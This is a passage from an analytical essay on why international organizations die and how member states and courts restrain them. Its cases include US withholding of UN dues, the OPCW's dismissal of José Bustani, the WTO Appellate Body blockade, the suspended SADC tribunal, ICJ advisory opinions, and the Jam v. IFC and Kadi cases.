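The true effect of staff size is probably smaller than these estimates. Exact staff numbers were available for only 100 of the 150 organizations, and most of the missing numbers were for organizations that had ended. Debre and Dijkstra classed an organization as small if the literature gave no sign of a sizeable staff, so some defunct organizations may count as small only because they left few records. They also added six prominent organizations to their random sample, including the UN, the International Monetary Fund and NATO, all of which still exist. Finally, they left open the possibility that powerful governments pay for large staffs in the organizations they most want to keep.

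Dijkstra and Debre's later study of major organizations points the same way. It counted an organization as major if at some point half of all existing states belonged to it, if it had strong powers such as a court or a means of coercing members, or if it had at least 50 staff. Of the 534 organizations in the dataset, 153 qualified. The dataset listed 16 of these (10 percent) as dead, compared with 33 percent of minor ones. None of the eleven that met all three criteria had died.

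After checking the records, the two researchers raised the number of deaths among major organizations to 21. They added the League of Nations and four others that the data had missed or classed differently. They kept some doubtful cases, including a commission against pollution in the river Moselle that still has a working secretariat in Trier, and concluded only that the true number lies between one and two dozen. Even with all 21, the death rate among major organizations is about 14 percent, less than half the rate among minor ones.

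### Do withdrawals kill organizations?

*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2024) combines data on withdrawals with the records of 532 organizations, 136 of which had died by 2014. It does not count replacements or mergers as deaths. Only 7 percent of the deaths came after a recorded withdrawal, and only 13 percent of withdrawals were followed by a death, however many years later. Even if the data miss some little-noticed withdrawals from small organizations, withdrawal cannot be the usual cause of death.

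They then estimated whether an organization was more likely to die in the year after a member announced its exit, allowing for region, mandate, size and the world wars. They found no significant effect from an average exit, or from several members leaving at once. But deaths are so rare that the estimate is very imprecise, and is compatible with an exit cutting the risk by 60 percent or multiplying it by six.

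They also removed two organizations so small that losing members almost amounted to dissolution. The G3, a trade group of Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela, fell below its three-member minimum when Venezuela left in 2006. Iran, Pakistan and Turkey withdrew from the Central Treaty Organization, a Cold War alliance, in 1979, leaving Britain as its only member.

When a founding member left, an organization's risk of death was about five times the usual level. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that a departing founder takes some of the organization's legitimacy and original purpose with it. The result probably rests on two or three deaths, since there were 74 such exits and about 0.7 percent of organizations die in any given year. The cases they describe also suggest that exit is often a symptom of existing trouble. The United States and Brazil, both founders of the International Tin Council,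 did not join its renewed treaty in 1982. New technology had already reduced demand for tin, and by 1985 the council could no longer support the price, so it would probably have failed even if both had stayed.

Most surprisingly, exits by economically powerful states were associated with longer survival of the organizations they left. These states, defined as those in the top fifth by economic output or among the organization's three largest economies, left 51 organizations, of which only five died by the researchers' count.

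Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas explain this in two ways. A powerful state's departure may push the remaining members to reform the organization or cooperate more closely, and the state may later return. After the United States announced in 1995 that it was leaving the UN Industrial Development Organization, the organization lost a quarter of its budget, cut staff and restructured. The United States did not return, but Britain and Germany stayed because of the reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money. UNESCO is their main example of reform followed by return, though a new director-general contributed at least as much to its reforms as withdrawal did.

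This may have happened in some organizations, but the statistical evidence for it is weak. The model puts the risk of death after a powerful state's exit at practically zero, which almost certainly means that no organization in the data died in the year after such an exit. But with only about 100 of these exits and a normal death rate, the chance of seeing no deaths would be about even if the exits had no effect. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report mostly similar results over longer periods, so the pattern may not be pure chance. However, the effects of both founders' and powerful states' exits lose statistical significance when time is measured from the date an exit takes effect.

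Even if the longer-run pattern is real, powerful states may simply belong to sturdier organizations. The study's model controls for the number of members but not for the size of the secretariat, which was the best predictor of survival in Debre and Dijkstra's study. Reinsberg (2024) offers another reason in *Institutional overlap and the survival of intergovernmental organisations*. He found that organizations last longer when their work overlaps with that of others that share some of their members, especially when the most powerful states dominate both. He argues that powerful states keep several similar organizations going so that they can take each issue to the one most likely to give them what they want. If so, these organizations would tend to survive whether or not one powerful member left.

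Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also found that exits followed by a return were associated with a lower risk of the organization's death, and permanent exits with a somewhat higher one. But a state can return only to an organization that still exists, so this comparison would favour returns even if they had no effect. The evidence is much stronger for their cautious claim that most exits are not fatal than for the idea that a powerful state's exit strengthens an organization.

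### Deaths from overreach

Dijkstra and Debre list a main cause of death for 19 of their 21 major organizations, and none of the 19 died mainly because it exceeded its powers. Six ended as states built a more ambitious order after the Second World War. Others lost their purpose or their leading power, or lost their work to a competitor. The closest case is the Central American Research Institute for Industry, which closed because of mismanagement.

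Overreach may still end some organizations. Dijkstra and Debre sorted causes of death by whether states had stopped needing the cooperation or the organization had failed to provide it, and an organization that does too much fits neither description well. Members that object to what an organization does may also replace it and give a more diplomatic reason. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that states may use succession to regain control over staff who pursue their own aims, or to get around members that block reform, but she did not test either idea. Some of the 61 successions in her study could therefore have been meant to discipline the organization, but identifying them would require reading the negotiating records.

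Survival is just as hard to interpret. An organization may survive because it kept to its mandate, because its members corrected it in time, or because they tried and failed to stop it. Large secretariats are probably the best able to act against their members' wishes, and organizations that have them are also the least likely to die. None of these datasets records whether an organization exceeded its powers, so they cannot show how often this goes unpunished.

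## How can members restrain an organization that exceeds its mandate?

Governments seldom close an organization when they object to what it is doing. They are more likely to withhold their dues, remove its head, refuse to fill its posts or shut down the organ responsible. Any of these measures can stop an organization from acting. But members can take them without first showing that the organization broke a rule, so governments have used them against bodies that were merely inconvenient as well as bodies that may have exceeded their powers.

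### Withholding dues from the United Nations

Since 1980 the US Congress has refused to pay for particular UN activities, including work on Palestinian rights and a conference centre in Addis Ababa (Bite, *U.N. System Funding*, report for Congress, 2002). It has usually withheld the share of the cost that American dues would cover. This rarely stops the activity, because dues go into a common budget. If the United States withholds its quarter of the cost of a $10 million activity, the UN is $2.5 million short overall and can cut spending anywhere.

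A 1985 US law withheld 20 percent of the country's UN dues until members had budget votes in proportion to what they paid. The UN never adopted weighted voting, but it has passed its budgets by consensus since 1988, which gives a large contributor more influence than it would have with one vote among many.

The largest dispute was over peacekeeping. In 1994 Congress capped American payments at 25 percent of the cost, while the UN kept billing the United States for about 31 percent. By January 1999 the United States owed $1.294 billion and had only narrowly kept its vote in the General Assembly, according to GAO. It was refusing to pay $472 million of that on legal or policy grounds.

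Congress agreed that year to pay $926 million, with about two dozen conditions, after almost three years of delay (Time). Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and Joe Biden, its senior Democrat, wrote the terms.

| Instalment | Main conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | The UN had not taxed Americans, created a standing army or taken control of American parks | Paid in December 1999 |
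| $582 million, including a $107 million credit | American share of the regular budget cut from 25 to 22 percent, and of peacekeeping to 25 percent | Congress relaxed the peacekeeping condition in October 2001 |
| $244 million | Lower dues, independent inspectors and tighter budgets at the UN and three agencies | Still unpaid in May 2002 |

To release the $582 million, the American ambassador, Richard Holbrooke, had to persuade other governments to pay more. In December 2000 the General Assembly cut the American share of the regular budget to 22 percent. It also cut the peacekeeping share from about 30.4 to 28.14 percent, with further reductions to follow. Many countries had already set their budgets for 2001, so Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, offered about $34 million to cover the difference for a year. The peacekeeping rate still exceeded the legal limit, so Congress had to amend the law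 before it could pay.

Paying a lower share of the regular budget saved the United States about $39 million in 2002. The budget is much larger in 2026, so the same three-percentage-point reduction saves about $104 million, which the other members pay instead.

Biden told the Senate in February 2001 that he would have preferred to pay the arrears first and set conditions for later payments, but no UN supporter had gotten any of the money out of Congress that way (Congressional Record (2001)). He also thought the other members were happier with the United States than they had been for at least a decade.

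This is the best evidence that withholding can work. The terms were public, the UN could meet most of them, and the United States paid when it did. But the main concession was lower American dues, which had little to do with whether the UN had exceeded its mandate. The conditions that did concern the UN's powers were mostly attached to the first instalment. They ruled out things the UN had never done, so it met them without changing its conduct.

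The agreement did not end the arrears. The UN now bills the United States for 26.15 percent of peacekeeping costs, but US law still caps its payments at 25 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026). That gap alone adds about $60 million a year to a peacekeeping debt that had reached $2.95 billion by September 2026.

The second Trump administration withheld most of its payments to the UN before setting out its terms. In April 2026 it circulated nine "quick-hit" reforms it wanted before releasing more money, including a new pension system, less business-class travel and steps to counter Chinese influence (Reuters' *US conditions for paying UN dues include China curbs* (2026)). The secretary-general, António Guterres, replied that the debt was "non-negotiable" (Arab News' *UN’s Guterres says money owed by US is ‘non-negotiable’* (2026)).

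Brett Schaefer of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group, told Congress that financial pressure had historically been the most effective way to reform the UN. In *Leveraging US Funding and Influence for Reform in the United Nations* (2026), he put the cut to the UN's 2026 budget at $270 million, less than half the $570 million that the American ambassador Jeff Bartos claimed. The lower figure matches the difference between the approved budgets for 2025 and 2026.

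The United States had less success with oversight. A cash shortage forces an organization to spend less, but not to accept closer supervision. Congress required the State Department to seek written agreements giving American auditors access to the financial data of each organization it funds. In June 2026 the department reported that it had signed none with UN bodies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026).

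### The chemical weapons inspectors run short

Schaefer also warned that organizations can cope with late American payments but that "no payment at all is very disruptive", especially when the United States does not explain what it wants. For example, the new director-general of the chemical weapons inspectorate (OPCW), Sabrina Dallafior, told members in November 2026 that it lacked a quarter of its $91 million annual budget.

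By October the United States had paid only 20 percent of its €17 million contribution to the OPCW for the year, according to an American weapons expert quoted in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) put the total shortfall at about €20 million. If the United States had paid nothing more by then, its unpaid €13.6 million made up about two-thirds of the shortfall.

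The organization had already spent its €8 million reserve. Dallafior asked all divisions to pause operations from 1 December and review their plans for 2027. She said the planned operations would have to stop from 1 January unless the arrears were paid very soon (Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026)). The pause affects deployments to Syria, where inspectors and the new authorities have found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons and are preparing to destroy them.

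The unpaid US dues to the OPCW probably result from the administration's general freeze on payments while it reviews US memberships. The United States does not seem to have been trying to correct the OPCW, since the administration had asked Congress to fund it in the 2026 budget. If the freeze is the cause, the OPCW cannot do anything to end the pressure, and the delay in destroying Syria's weapons hurts the United States as well as everyone else.

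### Removing the head: José Bustani

In 2002 the United States wanted the OPCW to remove its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani. Members had re-elected him by acclamation in May 2000, a year early and with American support, for a term that would end in May 2005.

The campaign took less than three months. In January 2002 American officials asked Brazil to recall Bustani, and Brazil answered that it had no say over an international official. On 28 February they asked Bustani to resign, and he refused. In March the United States proposed a motion of no confidence in him at the 41-member Executive Council. The motion needed two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes, and got 17, with 5 against and 18 abstentions.

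The United States then called a special session of the Conference of the States Parties, the OPCW's plenary. On 22 April it voted 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to end Bustani's appointment immediately, according to the OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002).

A motion in the plenary needs two-thirds of the members "present and voting", and abstentions do not count as votes. The motion therefore needed 37 of the 55 votes cast, and it passed with 48, or 87 percent. If the plenary had counted abstentions as the Council does, the motion would have failed, because it would have needed 66 of 98 votes. Its 48 supporters were about a third of the organization's 145 members.

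The abstaining states could have saved Bustani. The vote was 48 in favour and seven against, and 25 votes against would have defeated the motion, so 18 of the 43 abstaining states would have had to vote no. They could not easily claim to have misunderstood the rule, because Bustani had written to foreign ministers three weeks earlier to explain that an abstention would in effect count against him. OPCW's *Information Relevant to Item 3 of the Provisional Agenda* (2002) reproduces the letter.

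Many of the abstaining states may have feared for the budget. The United States paid 22 percent of it and had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed, according to an OPCW official in Brugger's *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (2002). Bustani told the session that the United States had already paid half of its €12 million for the year (OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002)). The remaining members would have had to raise their dues by about a seventh to replace the other €6 million. Bustani thought this a small price for the organization's independence.

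Some of the American charges did allege overreach. The United States complained that Bustani had offered his inspectors to the UN bodies dealing with Iraq's weapons, despite members' objections. It also accused him of threatening punitive inspections of industrial sites in five states that had complained to him. If he made that threat, he seriously abused a lawful power. Other charges concerned his finances, his manner and an attempt to remove his deputy.

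Bustani replied that auditors had found no mismanagement and that members had set the budget too low. He said that trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention was part of his job, because members had told him to seek universal membership.

Two former American officials later agreed with Bustani about that, though they thought he should have consulted Washington. One of them, Avis Bohlen, said the Iraq initiative had convinced her superior, John Bolton, that Bustani had to go, according to an Associated Press article in the Sun Journal. The United States invaded Iraq eleven months after the vote. Inspections that found no chemical weapons would have weakened its case for war.

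The resolution's only ground was a "lack of confidence" in the director-general (OPCW's *Draft Decision Under Item Three of the Provisional Agenda* (2002)), and the plenary did not decide which charges were true. Bustani had offered to accept an independent investigation, but the United States had declined.

The dismissed director-general of the OPCW took his case to the Administrative Tribunal that the International Labour Organization had inherited from the League of Nations. The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction, because the director-general was not a staff member and the plenary's decision was political. The judges rejected both arguments. They held that ending an official's appointment early was an administrative decision, even if the reasons were political.

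The Administrative Tribunal found Bustani's dismissal unlawful in *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered on 16 July 2003. It reasoned that giving the plenary "unfettered discretion" to dismiss the organization's head would leave officials open to pressure and political change. It accepted that grave misconduct might exceptionally justify dismissal, but only after the official had been able to present a defence to an independent and impartial body. The tribunal set the decision aside and awarded Bustani his pay up to May 2005, less anything he had already received on leaving, plus €50,000 in damages and €5,000 in costs.

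The judgment did not reinstate him. He had not asked for that, and the members had appointed a successor, Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina, a year earlier. The ruling made it more expensive to dismiss a director-general unlawfully, but members willing to pay can still do it.

Such threats do not always succeed. In July 2026 the General Assembly voted overwhelmingly to give the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, another four years, although the United States had threatened to reassess its funding (Brunnstrom (2026), *UN assembly approves mandate extension for rights chief, despite US warning*). Russia and Israel also opposed him. The United States had many allies against Bustani, including Germany, Japan and Britain, and their support probably mattered as much as its money. By 2026 the United States had also withheld so much from the UN that a threat to withhold more was less frightening.

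### Blocking appointments: the WTO's Appellate Body

The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body heard appeals in trade disputes between governments. Three of its seven members heard each case, and members served four-year terms that could be renewed once. The WTO's member governments fill vacancies by consensus, so one government's objection can keep a seat empty.

American governments of both parties accused the Appellate Body of overreach. Under WTO rules, its rulings "cannot add to or diminish the rights and obligations" of members. The United States argued that the judges had broken this rule by treating their earlier rulings as precedent and deciding questions that a case did not require. It also objected that they missed the 90-day limit for appeals and finished cases after their terms had ended. These complaints grew out of several cases the United States had lost over anti-dumping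 duties, which countries charge on imports sold at unfairly low prices.

In May 2016 the Obama administration blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea on the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body because of rulings he had taken part in. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. Only three members were left by October 2018, and the terms of two of them ended on 10 December 2019. Since then the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear new appeals.

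Other governments accepted some of the American criticisms. In 2019 New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, drafted a text that reaffirmed the 90-day limit, restricted the work of judges whose terms were ending and stated that past rulings were not binding precedent. The United States rejected it, arguing that new wording would not help until governments understood why the judges had ignored the old wording.

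The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body has had no members since the last one's term ended in November 2020. Joe Biden's administration continued to block appointments. A group that grew to 130 governments proposed more than eighty times to fill the seats, and the United States refused each time.

The block has affected far more than the rulings the United States disliked. The WTO cannot adopt a panel's decision while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses before a panel can appeal to a body with no judges and leave the case unresolved. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after losing a case the European Union brought against its ban on exporting nickel ore. The United States did the same the following month with rulings against its steel and aluminium tariffs. More than fifty WTO members, including the European Union, China and Japan, have agreed to settle appeals among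 themselves by arbitration, but the agreement does not bind the United States.

The United States stopped the conduct it had complained about and gave up almost nothing to do so. But it had objected to how the judges handled appeals, and it ended up with no appeals at all. It also turned down a draft that addressed most of its stated complaints, so keeping the Appellate Body to its rules was probably not its main aim.

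### Suspending a court: the Southern African tribunal

The Southern African Development Community (SADC), a regional bloc, set up a tribunal in Windhoek, Namibia, that began work in 2005. In 2007 Mike Campbell, a white Zimbabwean farmer, sued his government there, which was seizing farms for redistribution. Zimbabwe had changed its constitution so that owners received no compensation for the land and could not challenge the seizures in court. Another 77 farmers joined the case.

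On 28 November 2008 the tribunal ruled that Zimbabwe had broken the bloc's treaty by denying the farmers a hearing and discriminating by race. It ordered the government to protect the remaining farmers' possession of their land and compensate three farmers it had already evicted. Zimbabwe refused to comply, and the tribunal reported this to the Summit, which consists of the bloc's heads of state and government.

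The Summit did not act against Zimbabwe. In August 2010 it ordered a review of the tribunal and did not renew judges' expiring terms, which left too few judges to hear cases. The independent reviewer concluded in 2011 that the tribunal had been acting within its powers, but that May the leaders barred it from hearing new or pending cases. In 2014 they adopted a protocol for a new tribunal that would hear only disputes between states, so a farmer like Campbell could not have used it.

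Zimbabwe had a legal argument. SADC had no human rights treaty, and the tribunal relied on a clause that listed human rights and the rule of law among the bloc's principles. A judge could reasonably doubt whether such a general clause allowed individuals to sue over land. But if the leaders thought the tribunal's jurisdiction was too broad, they could have amended its protocol while it kept working. Instead they shut it down first, and Zimbabwe, which had lost the case, took part in the decision.

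South African lawyers then challenged their own government. On 11 December 2018 the Constitutional Court held that President Jacob Zuma had acted unlawfully by taking part in the suspension and signing the 2014 protocol. The judges reasoned that a president could not help to dismantle the tribunal in breach of a treaty that South Africa's Parliament had approved. They ordered the government to withdraw the signature, and Zuma's successor, Cyril Ramaphosa, did so in 2019.

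The judgment bound only South Africa. It made it harder for the South African government to support the new protocol, which may help keep the protocol from coming into force and the weaker tribunal from replacing the old one. But the old tribunal has not reopened, so the judgment has not given anyone a court to go to.

### Who can use these methods, and at what cost?

| Method | Who can use it | Time taken | Main damage to others |
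|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding dues (UN, 1999) | A large contributor, alone | About a year from the law to lower dues | Cash shortages, and higher dues for other members |
| Removing the head (OPCW) | Two-thirds of the votes cast | Under three months | Less secure heads, and compensation |
| Blocking appointments (WTO) | Any member, alone | More than two years | No binding appeals |
| Suspending a court (SADC) | The leaders, by consensus | Under two years from the ruling | No hearing for individuals |

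Small states can make the least use of these methods, although they may need them most. In the invented Volcano Organization, the director-general's false eruption alert harmed member H. If H withheld its annual contribution of $1 million, the organization would lose only 2 percent of its $50 million budget, and H might lose its vote. To remove the director-general, H would need the support of most other members. Member A, which the alert did not harm, contributes $14 million and could probably force a change alone.

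Blocking appointments is the exception, because a consensus rule gives a small state the same power as a large one. In practice, a small state that blocked appointments would face heavy pressure from the others. The United States could ignore the 130 governments asking it to stop blocking them, partly because those governments did not want a trade war with it.

Acting quickly is an advantage only if members are sure of their facts. OPCW members removed Bustani before anyone had examined the charges, and his successor was in office by the time judges heard the case. Withholding money is slower but easier to reverse, since the organization can resume work when the payment arrives. It is also the least targeted option. If the United States withheld money from the OPCW over a dispute, for example, the cut could also disrupt unrelated work on Syria's undeclared weapons.

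### Correcting overreach or punishing a body for its work

A government's motives are a poor guide to whether it is correcting an organization or punishing it, because a state can complain for selfish reasons and still be right about the law. The United States disliked losing cases over anti-dumping duties, for example, but it was right that the WTO's Appellate Body missed its deadlines.

It is more useful to ask what the organization could have done to end the pressure. Of these cases, the Helms–Biden law gave the organization the clearest way to do so, because it listed its conditions and Congress released money as the UN met them. The Appellate Body's critics named the rules it had broken but then rejected a text that restated those rules. Bustani could have satisfied the United States only by resigning, and the Windhoek tribunal could have satisfied Zimbabwe only by ruling in its favor.

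It also matters whether anyone except the complaining state examined the complaint. No one else had examined the complaint against Bustani before the vote. The SADC leaders commissioned an independent review and then disregarded it, which is fairly strong evidence that they objected more to the tribunal's judgment than to how it used its powers.

Budget disputes are harder to judge, because members are entitled to decide what an organization spends. In June 2026 China, backed by Russia, tried to cut many human rights posts from UN peacekeeping, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China* (2026). European and other delegations saved most of them. China could defend the cuts as a way to save money, but not as a correction of overreach, because the staff were carrying out mandates from the Security Council, where China could have vetoed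 them.

Members could make these disputes easier to judge by agreeing on a procedure in advance. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no clause on removing the director-general. Such a clause could list the grounds for dismissal and require a hearing before an independent panel, as the judges in Bustani's case thought necessary. This process would take longer than three months, but members who feared immediate harm could suspend the director-general on full pay until it ended. Large contributors may prefer the present arrangement because it lets them remove a director-general without proving grounds for dismissal.

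## Can a court restrain an international organization?

No court has a general power to annul the acts of international organizations. The International Court of Justice can advise on whether an organization has kept within its powers, but only when an authorized body asks, and that body is often the one whose conduct is in doubt. National courts usually have to dismiss claims against international organizations because the organizations have immunity. They have had more effect by reviewing what their own authorities do to carry out an organization's decisions.

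### Why no court can simply annul

In its 1971 Namibia opinion, the International Court of Justice stated that it had no power of judicial review over UN organs, though it still examined the objections to their decisions. In most countries, by contrast, a company can ask a judge to cancel an unlawful fine from a ministry. Some of the delegates who drafted the UN Charter in 1945 wanted the Court to have the final word on what the Charter meant, but the conference did not agree. As a result, "each organ must, in the first place at least, determine its own jurisdiction" (International Court of Justice, 1962).

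The Court also gives binding judgments, but only in cases between states. A state cannot sue an organization there.

States can give judges more power by treaty. The European Union's Court of Justice can annul acts of the EU's institutions, and a person or company can ask it to annul an act that directly and individually concerns them. Under the 1944 convention on civil aviation, a state can appeal to the International Court of Justice against the aviation organization's council's ruling on a dispute between members. Staff tribunals, like the one that ruled for José Bustani, can set aside employment decisions.

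Governments have mostly not wanted such a court for global bodies. They can argue that an organization dealing with a war or an epidemic cannot wait for judges, and that any of 190 members could tie it up in litigation. These are fair arguments against letting a court stop a decision in advance, but weaker ones against letting it rule afterwards.

### Advisory opinions

Under Article 96 of the Charter, the General Assembly and the Security Council may ask the Court for an advisory opinion on any legal question. The Assembly has authorized a few other UN organs and most of the UN's specialized agencies to request opinions, but an agency's question must fall within the scope of its activities. The chemical weapons inspectorate (OPCW) is not a specialized agency, so it needs the General Assembly's permission. Individual states and the UN secretary-general cannot request an opinion.

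A state that thinks an organization has exceeded its powers therefore has to win a vote to put the question to the Court, usually in the body it is complaining about. A majority that prefers ambiguity can decline to ask, as the WHO's members did over Argentina's withdrawal. The majority also chooses the wording of the question. In 1961 the General Assembly rejected a French amendment that would have asked whether its peacekeeping spending had conformed to the Charter. The Court said it could consider the point anyway, according to the International Court of Justice's summary of *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962).

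The opinions are not binding unless a treaty makes them so. For example, the UN and its members have agreed to accept the Court's opinion as decisive when they disagree about the UN's immunity. In four opinions on organizations' powers and duties, the delay varied a lot:

| Subject | Time from request to opinion | Vote | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maritime safety committee, 1960 | Over 14 months | 9 to 5 | The organization replaced the committee |
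| UN peacekeeping costs, 1962 | 7 months | 9 to 5 | Some members still refused to pay |
| WHO office in Egypt, 1980 | 7 months | 12 to 1 | The office stayed in Egypt |
| WHO question on nuclear weapons, 1996 | 34 months | 11 to 3 | The WHO got no answer |

### A committee with the wrong members

The first of these cases was the easiest to correct. The Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization, now the International Maritime Organization, had a safety committee of 14 states. Its treaty required at least eight of them to be "the largest ship-owning nations". In January 1959 the plenary had a list of members by registered tonnage, with Liberia third and Panama eighth, but it elected neither. Foreigners owned many of the ships registered in the two countries.

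The plenary's defenders argued that the word "elected" left it free to choose, and that a ship should count only if it belonged to nationals of its flag state. In *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1960), the International Court of Justice rejected both arguments. It reasoned that a free choice would have defeated the guarantee that the largest fleets would predominate, and that registered tonnage was a certain and practical test. It therefore found the committee unlawful.

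In 1961 the plenary dissolved the committee, elected a new one that included Liberia and Panama, and confirmed what the old one had done. Advisory opinions probably work best in cases like this. The treaty contained a fairly precise rule, the plenary had itself agreed to request the opinion, on Liberia's proposal, and the majority lost only two seats by complying.

### The presumption that an organization is within its powers

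*Certain Expenses* was a dispute about the cost of peacekeeping in the Middle East and the Congo. The Soviet Union and France refused to pay. The objectors mainly argued that peace and security were the Security Council's responsibility, so the General Assembly could not bill members for such operations.

The Court disagreed. The Charter gives the Council "primary" but not exclusive responsibility for peace. Only the Council can order coercive action, but these forces were not coercing any state. The Assembly can also divide the UN's expenses among the members.

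The judges also set out a two-step test for whether an act is *ultra vires*. The first step is to check whether the act serves one of the UN's purposes. Spending that serves none of them is not an expense of the UN, but if an act seems appropriate for one of them, "the presumption is that such action is not *ultra vires* the Organization". The second step is to check whether the right organ took the act. An act that is within the UN's purposes but comes from the wrong organ is irregular, yet it may still bind the organization towards outsiders, much as a company may have to honour a contract that its agent had no authority to sign.

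This test heavily favours the organization. The UN's purposes include peace, human rights and economic cooperation, and almost any programme could be said to serve one of them. The presumption protects suppliers and soldiers, who should not lose their pay because governments disagree about the Charter, but it gives little help to a minority that has lost a vote. Sir Percy Spender, an Australian judge who agreed with the result, warned that majority rule inside the UN might in practice allow it to act beyond its powers.

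The General Assembly accepted the opinion, which settled the law in the UN's favour, but the Soviet Union and France still did not pay. When the United States dropped its demand in 1965 that the Soviet Union lose its Assembly vote, its ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, said that it reserved the same right to refuse payment.

### The two WHO cases

In 1996 the Court declined to answer the WHO's question on nuclear weapons because it fell outside the agency's mandate. The World Health Assembly had added the words "including the WHO Constitution" to the question, but according to the United Nations summary, an agency cannot ask the Court to interpret its constitution on matters outside its functions.

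The Court could rule on this overreach only because the overreach was itself a request to the Court. If the World Health Assembly had instead passed a resolution declaring nuclear weapons illegal, opponents would have needed a majority in a body entitled to request an opinion to bring it before the Court.

The 1980 case was about how an organization may use a power that it clearly has. After Egypt made peace with Israel, other Arab states wanted to move the WHO's regional office from Alexandria to Amman in Jordan. Nobody disputed that the WHO could choose where to put its offices, but members disagreed about whether the notice terms in its 1951 agreement with Egypt applied to the move. Those terms let either side ask to revise the agreement and, if a year of talks failed, end it on two years' notice.

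In *Interpretation of the Agreement of 25 March 1951* (1980), the International Court of Justice decided that the answer did not depend on that clause. A host state and an organization owe each other cooperation and good faith, so the WHO and Egypt had to consult on the conditions for a move and negotiate an orderly transfer. Whichever side wanted the move had to give reasonable notice. The Court did not fix a period, but it pointed to the clause and to the twelve months in the Vienna Convention as indications of what would be reasonable.

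Judge Platon Morozov of the Soviet Union dissented. He thought the Court was being drawn into a political conflict and had replaced the WHO's questions with its own. He was right that the Court had rewritten them, but an answer limited to the clause might have left both sides without a workable rule. The office never moved to Amman. The duty to consult gave members time to reconsider, though Arab politics also changed in the following years.

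### Immunity and the power plant in Gujarat

People harmed by an organization usually sue in a national court, where the organization can claim immunity. The UN's immunity is close to absolute. In 2016 a US appeals court dismissed a suit by Haitians over the cholera that UN peacekeepers had almost certainly brought to their country in 2010, causing an epidemic that killed about 10,000 people. A treaty requires the UN to provide a way of settling private disputes, but it had refused to hear the Haitians' claims. The judges held that breaking this duty did not remove its immunity.

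Other organizations have less protection in the United States. In 2008 the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for lending to companies, lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India, with environmental conditions attached. The plant's neighbours, including farmers and fishermen, complained of salt in their fresh water, coal dust and a cooling system that killed fish. The IFC's own ombudsman found that the plant had not met the conditions, according to the neighbours' lawyers, Herz, Simons and colleagues, in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*. The neighbours sued the IFC in Washington in 2015.

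The first question was how much immunity the IFC had. A 1945 law gives international organizations the "same immunity" as foreign governments, which had nearly complete immunity at the time. In 1976 Congress allowed people to sue foreign governments over their commercial activity in the United States. The IFC argued that its immunity remained at the 1945 level. On 27 February 2019 the Supreme Court held 7–1 that international organizations have the same immunity that foreign governments have today (SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corp*).

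The neighbours still lost, because the 1976 law requires a suit to be "based upon" activity in the United States, and the federal appeals court in Washington found that the core of their complaint lay in India. In *Budha Ismail Jam, et al. v. International Finance Corporation* (2021), the judges compared the case with that of a traveller who bought a rail pass in the United States and was injured by a train in Austria. Nothing would have been wrong with the sale of the pass without the accident, just as nothing would have been wrong with the loan without the plant in India.

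The comparison is not exact. The Austrian government owned the railway, so its own alleged wrongdoing took place in Austria. The IFC did not run the plant, and the neighbours accused it of releasing money from Washington when it knew that the borrower was breaking the loan's conditions. The court answered that the law does not limit the inquiry to the defendant's own acts. If so, the IFC will rarely have to answer in an American court for harm from its projects, because it lends in developing countries.

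The neighbours also relied on the IFC's treaty, which allows people to sue it in countries where it has an office. In 2017 the appeals court had agreed that this looked like a complete waiver of immunity, but earlier cases obliged it to ask whether such suits benefit the organization. Suits by lenders do, because nobody would lend to a body that could ignore its debts. The court thought that suits by neighbours would harm the IFC more than they helped it. When the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in April 2022 (SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*), the litigation had lasted seven years and no judge had ruled on whether the IFC had been negligent.

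The 2019 ruling has helped other plaintiffs a little. In March 2022 the same appeals court let Cuban doctors continue part of a suit against the Pan American Health Organization. They alleged that it had sent payments for their forced work in Brazil through a Washington bank account and kept a fee, so the alleged conduct took place in the United States.

### Kadi and the Security Council's sanctions

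European judges reviewed a UN decision without claiming any power over the UN. In October 2001 a committee of the Security Council put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to al-Qaeda. The European Union then froze his assets by regulation, as it did for everyone on the list. Nobody told him what the evidence was, and the UN had no court or tribunal that could hear his case.

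A lower EU court ruled against Kadi in 2005, reasoning that EU members must carry out the UN Security Council's decisions and that the UN Charter prevails over their other treaties. On 3 September 2008 the EU's Court of Justice reversed that ruling. It held that EU measures must respect fundamental rights even when they carry out a UN decision, and that the EU had denied Kadi a hearing and any effective review. It annulled the regulation as it applied to him, but left it in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure. The EU listed him again, and he won again in 2010 and on appeal in 2013.

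Critics objected that if every region put its own law above the Charter, the Council could no longer rely on governments to carry out sanctions. This is a serious objection, since sanctions are easier to evade when even one jurisdiction stops enforcing them. But the Council had provided no independent review of its own. In December 2009 it created an ombudsperson to examine requests from people on the al-Qaeda list, and it later gave her recommendations more weight. Its committee took Kadi off the list in October 2012, after she reviewed his case.

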